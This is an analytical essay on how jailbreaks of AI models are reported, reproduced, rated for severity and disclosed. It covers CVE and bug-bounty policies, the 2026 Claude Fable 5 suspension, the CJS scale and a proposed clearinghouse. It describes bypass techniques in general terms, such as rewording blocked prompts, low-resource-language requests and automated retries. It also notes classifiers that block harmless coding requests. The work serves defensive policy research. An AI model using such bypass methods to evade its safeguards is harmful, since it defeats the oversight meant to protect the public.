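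The CVE Program's recent *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers for an initial six months. It covers software flaws that they discover with the help of AI, not jailbreaks of their models. Participants need reproducible evidence, a human check of each finding and, ideally, a range of affected versions. These requirements are ordinary for software, but most jailbreak reports would not easily meet them.

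NVIDIA is probably right that a CVE for a bare model would rarely help anyone. The case for giving CVEs to deployed products is stronger, but the rule on imperfect defences still excludes most jailbreaks. People who want a public record of jailbreaks will probably get one sooner from a separate catalogue that borrows the useful parts of CVE.

### What AI companies accept

A researcher with a jailbreak also needs somewhere to send it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) examined the public disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no reporting channel for 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) had policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table shows how many times policies accepted or excluded some common types of problem.

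| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These policies make much the same distinction as the CVE examples. Companies readily accept reports that someone could steal data or exceed their permissions, but are much less receptive to reports that describe only what the model wrote.

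Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. This makes sense if the aim is to protect one customer from another, and it helps explain why prompt injection, where an outsider attacks the user, does better in the table. But it leaves out the jailbreaks that worry people most, where the user is the attacker and the victim is someone who never used the product.

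Five companies excluded some AI problems because they can't be reproduced. Meta's policy, for example, refers to issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said that the behaviour was expected, and two said that they couldn't patch the problem. Staff can't investigate every odd output, but a consistency requirement, taken literally, would exclude an attack that works three times in ten, which anyone could exploit within a few minutes. A better rule would require a minimum success rate over a stated number of attempts.

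Piao and colleagues classed nine companies as "active supporters" of AI vulnerability reports, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Four of the nine make exceptions to their exclusions for problems with strong evidence or good reproducibility. Anthropic has also expanded its bug bounty programme to cover jailbreaks. Eight other companies, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays no reward.

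The study doesn't show how companies treat the reports they receive. It covers public policies up to August 2025, and some companies run private programmes that only invited researchers can see. Companies whose policies don't mention AI may also be more generous in practice. Cursor's policy doesn't mention it, for example, but the company has fixed prompt injection flaws. Only 11 policies mention jailbreaks, so the split of three to eight is weak evidence about the other 250 or so companies.

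Responsibility is especially unclear for products built on another company's model. About half of the model developers in the study mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, compared with 17% of the other companies. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report problems with it.

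### Records designed for AI flaws

Several groups have tried to adapt software disclosure to AI. One proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure by Cattell and colleagues, requires an issue to be statistically valid but doesn't set a numerical threshold. Instead, the vendor publishes an extended model card describing what the system is for, how well it should perform and which weaknesses the vendor doesn't intend to fix. One sample card, for a malware detector, lists a false negative rate of 0.1. A report would have to show that the system performs worse than its card states.

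Suppose the vendor had promised, in the card for the model in the March test, that no more than 1% of attempts to get weapons instructions would succeed. If the true rate were 1%, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only about once in 9,000 tests. The vendor could still object that the tester had searched for the one request that fails and that the average over all weapons requests is below 1%. An independent panel would hear the appeal. It could ask for the vendor's internal data and review it without showing it to the tester, so the vendor could prove its point without publishing secrets.

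The scheme's weakness is that the vendor writes the card. A vague card makes almost any report hard to uphold, and a card that lists jailbreaks as a known limitation excludes them. The proposal partly addresses this with a rule that widespread uses of a model can become reportable even if the card doesn't mention them. Participants tried the process at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. They received model cards, prepared statistical reports with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, and could take disputes to a panel.

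CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published lessons in 2024 from doing the same for machine-learning flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that coordinators like CERT/CC have begun to handle AI problems, but that AI researchers rarely use these coordinators and many don't know they exist.

FLARE-AI is a web form for reporting flaws in any AI system. Following a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, it accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm. Its definition of a flaw resembles the broader clause of the CVE definition, but it covers violations of safety policies as well as security policies, so it includes jailbreaks.

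The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

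FLARE-AI's main improvement is that reporters can send one form to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* compares it to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses for software flaws. Unlike the CVE catalogue, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports. Two people who find the same jailbreak will produce two reports with different identifiers, and the recipients have to notice that they match. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested using software to detect reports with similar meanings.

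AVID publishes its records and distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a failure that keeps recurring. This distinction is useful for jailbreaks because many reports could be evidence of one underlying weakness. But AVID has concentrated on reports in its current release and hasn't published any new vulnerability records. Its 63 jailbreak reports from 2026 therefore aren't grouped by underlying weakness, and readers can't tell which of the jailbreaks a single fix might stop.

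AVID also grades reports by the strength of their evidence. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples, while a "measurement" needs data and a metric. A "detection" is a measurement that passes some threshold or statistical test. A screenshot of the March jailbreak would be an issue, and the full set of ten attempts could be a measurement. Of the 66 jailbreak and prompt injection reports, 54 are measurements and 12 are issues, so most should have quantitative evidence.

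The reports that follow these 66 would be easier for others to check because they record tests that ran named attacks from garak, an open-source testing program, against Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model whose weights anyone can download. The results may still depend on the garak version and the sampling settings.

### Which records include the test results

To check a jailbreak later, a second tester needs the success rate, the number of attempts, the settings and the test date, but none of these vulnerability records requires all four.

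| Record | Success rate | Number of attempts | Settings | Test date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | No | No | Affected versions, but no model settings | No, though dates can identify affected products |
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure template | No | No | No | No |
| FLARE-AI | Optional "statistical validation metrics" | No separate field | No separate field, but optional reproduction steps | A timestamp is required |
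| AVID's public index | No, but a "measurement" needs a metric | No | No | No, only the date reported |

The Coordinated Flaw Disclosure template has space for a set of inputs and outputs, but none for saying whether the reporter left out failed attempts. A vendor who receives three harmful outputs therefore can't tell whether they came from three attempts or three thousand. This gap is surprising because the disclosure process lets vendors reject reports on statistical grounds.

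Dates in these records are easy to misread. In AVID's index, 60 of the 66 jailbreak and prompt injection reports have the report date February 19, 2026. That is almost certainly when someone filed them as a batch, and the tests may have happened much earlier. The sample report that Longpre and colleagues print describes an attack published in 2024, but the only date it shows is when the report was created, in September 2025. It also gives the model's version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", an alias that OpenAI moved between snapshots.

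The same sample describes the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", which may help a developer sort incoming reports but can't be compared with a later success rate. FLARE-AI's optional session identifier field is more useful, because a provider can use it to find the original conversation in its logs.

FLARE-AI would be the easiest of these to improve. Its code is open, and it already asks at the start whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. If the reporter answers yes, the form could show four more fields for the number of successes, the number of attempts, the settings and the time of the test. Making all four compulsory would bring the form to ten required fields, compared with 13 on CERT/CC's. Someone with only a screenshot could enter one success and mark the number of attempts as unknown, so the developer would at least know that the report contained no success rate.

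## Severity ratings and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

A company that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which to deal with first, and a government may have to decide whether a jailbreak is dangerous enough to require it to step in. In June 2026, companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and a dispute over a single jailbreak took Anthropic's newest public model offline for almost three weeks.

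### Release, suspension and return

On June 9, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* introduced two versions of one model, more capable than any the company had made generally available before. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's classifiers had an unusually wide "safety margin": Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

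Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. US officials heard about this within days. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the government acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's post mentions neither point.

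On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The US had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model in this way. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

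While the model was offline, the government said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had seen only "verbal evidence". Both descriptions could be accurate, since one is about the source and the other is about the technique, but neither shows how often the jailbreak worked. Neither Anthropic's later post nor the CNAS account gives the number of attempts or successes, the interface, or the model's effort setting. Outsiders learned nothing about the results except that there were several successful outputs, one of them an exploit.

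### The comparison with weaker models

After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and many other weaker models could also find the flaws described in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit.

That is a good reason not to worry about those particular outputs, since anyone who wanted them could have used a model that was already available. But the models may have differed in how often they produced the outputs and how much help they needed. If Haiku 4.5 needed 200 attempts and a hint about where to look, while Fable 5 needed one attempt and no hint, the jailbreak would still have saved an attacker some work. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts any of the models needed.

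A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only what Amazon happened to get. The danger of a jailbreak depends on what else the same technique can make the model do, and researchers who only want to prove that a bypass exists may well stop at easy vulnerabilities. A better test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can find. If the test used 50 different ones and Fable 5's safeguards stopped the technique every time, its true success rate on such cases would probably be below 6%, by the rule of three. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models. It may have run a test like this with the government, but it published no results from one.

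Other evidence on Fable 5's safeguards doesn't settle the matter. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, and the search reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found none in July. These statements are compatible if the institute's jailbreak was narrow, but none of them is about Amazon's technique.

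### "Over 99% of cases"

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

To check this, a second tester would need to know whether a "case" is one of Amazon's original prompts sent again, a rewording of one, or the same technique applied to different code. Since rewording often makes a blocked attack work again, the test should include rewordings that Anthropic kept out of the training data.

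The number of cases matters too. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 independent attempts to show that the true block rate is above 99% if none gets through. It takes 473 if one gets through, and about 1,050 if five do. Anthropic probably ran at least this many, since a company can generate thousands of test prompts cheaply, but it didn't publish the count.

Readers would also need the old classifier's block rate on the same inputs, to tell how much the new one improved. They would need the rate of false alarms too, because a classifier could stop Amazon's technique 100% of the time by blocking every question about code. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

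When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Opus 4.8 answers, the user may get much the same output as before. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the output was low-risk.

The 99% figure has less outside confirmation than some coverage suggests. Anthropic says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an issue of a cybersecurity newsletter, reports this as CAISI independently verifying the 99% figure, which Anthropic's post doesn't say. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports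 only the general praise and attributes it to Anthropic. That praise covers both the old and new safeguards, so it also can't show that the new classifier made a difference.

CAISI or Amazon could still check the figure fairly easily by running the original prompts and a few hundred new rewordings against both classifiers, counting the blocks, and having an expert read whatever got through.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

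In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
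- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a step in between, for techniques that a standard testing effort would find.

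The grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. In Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, the highest level, and a harmless tutorial-style SQL injection example is CJS-0, the lowest.

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding scores amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, because $\log(ab)=\log a+\log b$. If a jailbreak becomes three times as useful to attackers and three times as easy to obtain, it is about nine times as serious. When one quantity is zero, the product is zero but the sum of the scores can still be large, so a famous, easy and useless jailbreak could get a high total. Anthropic avoids this by stopping the scoring and rating the jailbreak CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero.

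This rule would probably have decided the Amazon case. If weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain is zero or close to it, and a zero would make the other three scores irrelevant. Anthropic's main argument in June is now the first test on its scale. The test is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what a free tool offers shouldn't set off an emergency. But the draft lets the grader choose which tasks and other models to compare, and the result depends almost entirely on those choices.

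Graders may raise the initial level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output that is severe enough on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with other known ones. The rule makes it harder to argue for a lower rating after the level has been calculated, but it doesn't prevent low scores on the individual axes.

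### How the scale treats an attack that works only sometimes

None of the four axes measures success rate. The number of retries affects only the score for ease of weaponization. Anthropic would give a low score to a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries, and a high score to one that works "on the first or second try".

That rule is hard to apply to a small test. Suppose the March jailbreak had been about cyberattacks. With a true success rate of 30%, it would work within two tries 51% of the time. But three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, which puts the chance of success within two tries between 21% and 84%. Two reasonable graders could disagree about the score, and they would need more attempts to settle it.

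The rule also counts retries as work, even though they are often automatic. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300, and a short script can make 300 attempts unattended. Since the axis is supposed to measure human effort, automatic retries should hardly lower the score unless the provider notices them and suspends the account. A report would help the grader more by giving the success rate and the hours of human work separately.

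Unreliable content is a separate problem that lowers the score for capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 possible vulnerabilities and only five are real. Anthropic reasons that if it takes an expert to find the five, the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. This reasoning makes sense for output that is hard to check, but it makes less sense for exploit code, which an attacker can run to see whether it works.

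A grader can still give a very unreliable jailbreak a high rating. A jailbreak might work only once in a thousand attempts and on only one vulnerability, but that vulnerability could be new, critical and present in software that millions of people use. The jailbreak would score 0 for breadth and little for ease of weaponization, so its initial level may be low. Anthropic explicitly allows the grader to raise it, even if the technique is "narrow or unreliable". That seems right, because the attacker needs the jailbreak only once and can then use the vulnerability without the model. But readers can then infer very little from the final level about how often an attack works, since two jailbreaks rated CJS-3 could have success rates of 90% and 0.1%.

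### Log4Shell and the date of a rating

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging program used inside a huge number of other programs, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic gives three hypothetical examples in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw.

Two of the examples are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found the Log4Shell flaw at that time, so the capability gain and the severity are both high. The third is set today, when every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0. The model's behavior and the failure of its safeguards are the same in all three examples, and the rating drops only because other tools can now find the flaw.

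A drop in severity is different from decay, in which the attack's success rate falls. A jailbreak of an unchanged open-weight model might work 80% of the time for five years while its severity fell from critical to nothing. Someone who saw only the two ratings might conclude that the developer had fixed the vulnerability.

Ratings can also go up without any change to the model. A confidential technique scores 0 for discoverability but gets the full score the day someone posts it online. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools and models that the grader used for comparison. Readers can check and update a rating such as "CJS-1, June 30, 2026, compared with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7", which they can't do with "low severity" alone.

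When graders measure a jailbreak against other available tools, those tools can include AI models with weak safeguards. FAR.AI could buy a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for an average of $58. If graders count what an attacker could get from a jailbroken Grok, a serious failure in another company's model gets a lower rating. That may be right for a company deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, since the fix wouldn't stop an attacker who can use Grok instead. But it is misleading for a government that wants to know how much danger AI models pose in total, because every company could point to the others' models and rate its own jailbreaks low.

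### What software scoring got right and wrong

Software security has its own severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. It accounts for change over time by splitting the score into parts. According to the security company CyCognito, the base score covers features of a flaw that stay constant, the temporal score covers things that change, such as whether exploit code is available, and the environmental score adjusts for a particular organisation. For example, the Log4Shell vulnerability still has the base score of 10 it had in 2021.

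Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out the base formula for version 3.1. In the simpler of its two cases, where the flaw affects only the component that contains it, the formula is

$$\text{Base}=\text{Roundup}\left(\min\left[\text{Impact}+\text{Exploitability},\,10\right]\right)$$

$$\text{Exploitability}=8.22\times AV\times AC\times PR\times UI$$

The four factors rate how the attacker reaches the target, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read confidential data has an impact of about 3.6 and an exploitability of about 3.9, which gives a base score of 7.5. If the attack works only under conditions that the attacker can't control, the number for complexity falls from 0.77 to 0.44, and the base score drops to 5.9. CVSS therefore doesn't record a success rate either. It only rates complexity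 as low or high, which is less of a problem for software because most exploits either work nearly every time or don't work.

The CJS scale combines features that CVSS separates. Breadth and ease of weaponization should stay about the same as long as the system does, while capability gain and discoverability can change at any time. Publishing the four scores separately would fix most of this problem, because a later reader could update capability gain and discoverability and keep the other two scores.

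The bigger lesson from CVSS is that a severity score alone is a poor basis for deciding which flaws to fix. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government and much of industry set deadlines for fixing flaws mainly by base score, although the score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. It cites research that found prioritizing fixes by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its score-based deadlines with a decision procedure called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

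Another supplement to CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features and data from several security companies. According to the newsletter, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. Jailbreaks have no equivalent, and outsiders would find it hard to build one because usually only the provider can see who is using a jailbreak on a hosted model, whereas attacks on ordinary software leave traces on many companies' networks.

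Severity also depends on what the model is connected to. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's production systems. A single CJS level can't cover both, so a business that uses the model would have to adjust the rating for itself. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores.

### Who assigns the rating

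An obvious objection to the CJS scale is that companies would grade their own failures. A low rating saves a company work and bad publicity, and after June 2026 it might also keep a product on the market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how developers already have this kind of control without a scale. FAR.AI tests models before release for many leading developers, but the developers dispute its severity judgements, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

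One reasonable reply is that any grader would need the provider's help, because the provider can see its own logs and can test the model with and without its classifiers. Another is that software companies already play a similar role in the CVE system, where outsiders can dispute their decisions. A third is that Anthropic has published its criteria, so a researcher who disagrees with a rating can score the same jailbreak and say which axis they disagree on. But that works only if the researcher has the evidence, and in June outsiders didn't have enough to score Amazon's jailbreak under any system.

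CNAS would give the job to the government. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency take in new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models, and only then rate them. Its four axes overlap with Anthropic's but aren't the same:

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output, compared with what is already available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
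| Range of requests or tasks | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

Reproducing the attack before rating it is the most useful part of this proposal. It would have replaced "verbal evidence" with a count of attempts and successes, and the tests on other models would have provided an independent check of Anthropic's comparison. But the government isn't neutral either. It had already taken a side in June and shut down a product without publishing its evidence, so a government rating would need the same published record as a company's.

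The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards group and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, whose founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member too.

So far, the work has moved instead to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that each member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk and calls for more safeguards once a model passes certain capability thresholds. A severe jailbreak removes those safeguards, so members need to know when that has happened. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on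 November 10 that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The criteria named in the headline are capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, all of which were already in Anthropic's draft.

A shared scale makes it harder for one company to invent a flattering standard for itself, but the Forum's members are still the companies whose models would be rated. Whoever owns the scale, a simple way to test whether its ratings are reliable is to give the same 30 case files, with full transcripts and counts of attempts, to graders from a developer, a government and an outside laboratory, and compare the levels they assign. If the graders mostly agree, a government could act on a CJS-4 without trusting the company that issued it. If the developer's graders rate their own models one level lower than the others do, readers can raise the developer's ratings by one level to correct for it.

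## How much of an attack to publish, and when

Graders can read a full transcript in private, but a published report also reaches people who want to use the attack. The May tester could repeat the March jailbreak only because the March tester had shared its exact text. In March, anyone else with that text would probably have got a harmful answer within ten attempts. Reusing a published jailbreak takes very little work, as the 15-minute DeepSeek test showed.

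How much a tester has to publish depends on what others are supposed to repeat. They need the exact text to repeat a transcript or a success rate, but a description of the method may be enough to check a conclusion. If the attack is simple, the description is also enough to carry it out. For example, anyone who reads that requests in Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals can use a translation tool to write their own.

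Leaving out the details of a complicated attack may also protect less than expected. The five attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt from published papers, without the original code, still worked on about two-thirds of requests on average. But those papers were written to explain their methods, and a report that named only the broad class of attack would help an attacker much less.

### Why a published prompt becomes a poor test

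A developer who has the text of a jailbreak can block those words or train the model to refuse them without fixing the underlying weakness. A later tester who sends the same text will see it fail every time and may conclude that the weakness is gone. OpenAI had probably done this to many of the public jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues retested on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, since light rewording made them work again.

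Suppose someone sends the published March text 60 times after a supposed fix, and every attempt fails. By the rule of three, the success rate of that text is now below about 5%. A reworded version could still work 30% of the time, and this test would not detect it.

Keeping a prompt off the web delays this problem but doesn't prevent it, because every attempt on a hosted model sends the provider the text. Publishing the prompt makes it available to every other developer too, and they may collect it as training data. A private prompt is therefore the fairest test for models whose developers have never received it.

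### What developers' programmes allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. After Claude Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic also set up a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks.

| Programme | Who can report | Reward | What the finder may publish |
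|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing without consent |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 (2025) | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Anyone | None | The findings, after agreeing on the timing |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, asked for one prompt that would get answers to five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. The April NDA covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. It presumably applied to participants who failed as well as those who succeeded, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate unless OpenAI publishes the results.

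Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack a classifier system before its release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent, which amounts to an embargo with no end date. In the cyberattack channel, by contrast, researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

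Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyberattacks because the government had pressured it, not because the risk was lower. Another possible reason is that people can patch a software flaw after a jailbroken model reveals it, whereas instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous. That lasting danger is a good reason to keep the instructions secret permanently, but a weak reason to hide that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to stop it.

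There are fewer ways to report other jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes them from its bounty for software flaws but provides an email address for reporting them. Google directs users to the feedback tools in its products, SecurityWeek reported. Meta limits its language model bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. SpaceXAI's security contact file, published under the company's former name, xAI, directs jailbreak reports to the safety address that sent Barton-Cooper an automated reply. The file's expiry date was June 7, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed much the same limits at Google and Meta in July of that year, so neither company seems to have changed its position much.

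OpenAI also has a public bounty for other safety problems, which excluded jailbreaks when it was announced but accepted prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, provided they are "reproducible at least 50% of the time" (OpenAI, 2026). This is better than requiring consistent reproduction, but the announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts. If an attack's true success rate is exactly 50%, a reviewer who tries it ten times has a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes, and might reject it because of bad luck.

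In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top payout in its bug bounty programme to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the July reward for a universal biology jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure, which could give people who report jailbreaks a clearer point of contact.

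### The case for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that premature publication can cause serious harm, and they would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They object to the agreements covering anything else. Under current terms, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company can't be sure of being allowed to tell another company whose model it also works on. The agreements also lack a clear exception for telling a government. The public can't find out how often companies receive serious reports or how quickly they respond.

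They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable deadline. They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would work in roughly this order:

1. The clearinghouse checks the identity of the person reporting and takes in the jailbreak, at any time of year.
2. Outside specialists help to grade it against a scale that all the leading developers had a say in.
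3. All affected developers and the relevant government bodies hear about it at the same time, under a limited embargo.
4. When the embargo ends, the researcher can publish with credit and receives a bounty that the developers fund.
5. The clearinghouse publishes figures for each model on the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time to fix them.

The figures in the last step would be the most useful part for outsiders, but they are easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer receives ten reports and fixes six, after 5, 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 days. The other four are still open after 90 days. The median time to fix is 12 days for the six fixed reports but 25 days for all ten. A developer could lower the first median by leaving its hardest cases open, so the clearinghouse should also report the share still open.

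It also needs a strict definition of "fixed". If the clock stops when the submitted text no longer works, the fastest way to get a good score is to block that text. Stopping the clock only when unseen rewordings also fail would reward fixing the underlying weakness.

An embargo is harder to run across several companies than with one. If each of five developers has an 80% chance of finishing within 60 days, and their progress is independent, the chance that all five finish in time is only about a third. The clearinghouse would have to decide whether to wait for the slowest. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

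Parts of this system already exist. FLARE-AI can send one report to several recipients, and Mozilla's 0DIN bounty program covers flaws in many companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails. Researchers can first send a summary and a list of affected models, and 0DIN aims to decide within three business days whether the flaw is in scope. Researchers can therefore find out whether 0DIN wants the report before they hand over the prompt. The reward is much smaller than OpenAI's $50,000, so 0DIN is unlikely to attract jailbreaks that take months of specialist work.

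The US government also has a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, set up by a June 2 executive order. Anthropic has agreed to take part, notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. Government staff could then check whether a fix works, but the public would still depend on what they chose to publish.

### Why developers want confidentiality

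The main argument for keeping a jailbreak secret is that most people who would misuse it couldn't write one themselves. Anthropic accounts for this in its severity scale by giving public techniques the highest score for discoverability. OpenAI asks people who report software flaws to keep the details private until there is a fix or "sufficient mitigation", and the same reasoning applies to jailbreaks.

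Keeping a jailbreak secret gives more protection when another is hard to find. FAR.AI's average cost for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 was $58, so hiding one prompt would barely slow down a determined attacker. Its search found none for Claude Fable 5, so a prompt that did work on that model could be worth keeping secret for a long time. The case for an embargo is therefore strongest for the models with the strongest safeguards.

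Developers also have reason to doubt that embargoes suit jailbreaks. A software embargo usually ends with a patch. Meta, for instance, normally allows 90 days when it finds a flaw in someone else's code, but may wait longer if the project's release cycle requires it. Anthropic points out that software flaws are generally easier to patch than jailbreaks, and Google says that content problems need long-term work. If retraining only lowers an attack's success rate from 30% to 5%, the embargo has no clear end date.

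In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had a new classifier running within three weeks of the government's order, so a company can respond to a specific technique well within 60 days when it has to. But the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and a company facing dozens of reports might not accept that side effect each time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a less respectable motive for ignoring jailbreak reports, since a written record of a known danger could help people sue the company later. They note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but it isn't evidence that any company has ignored a jailbreak report to avoid lawsuits.

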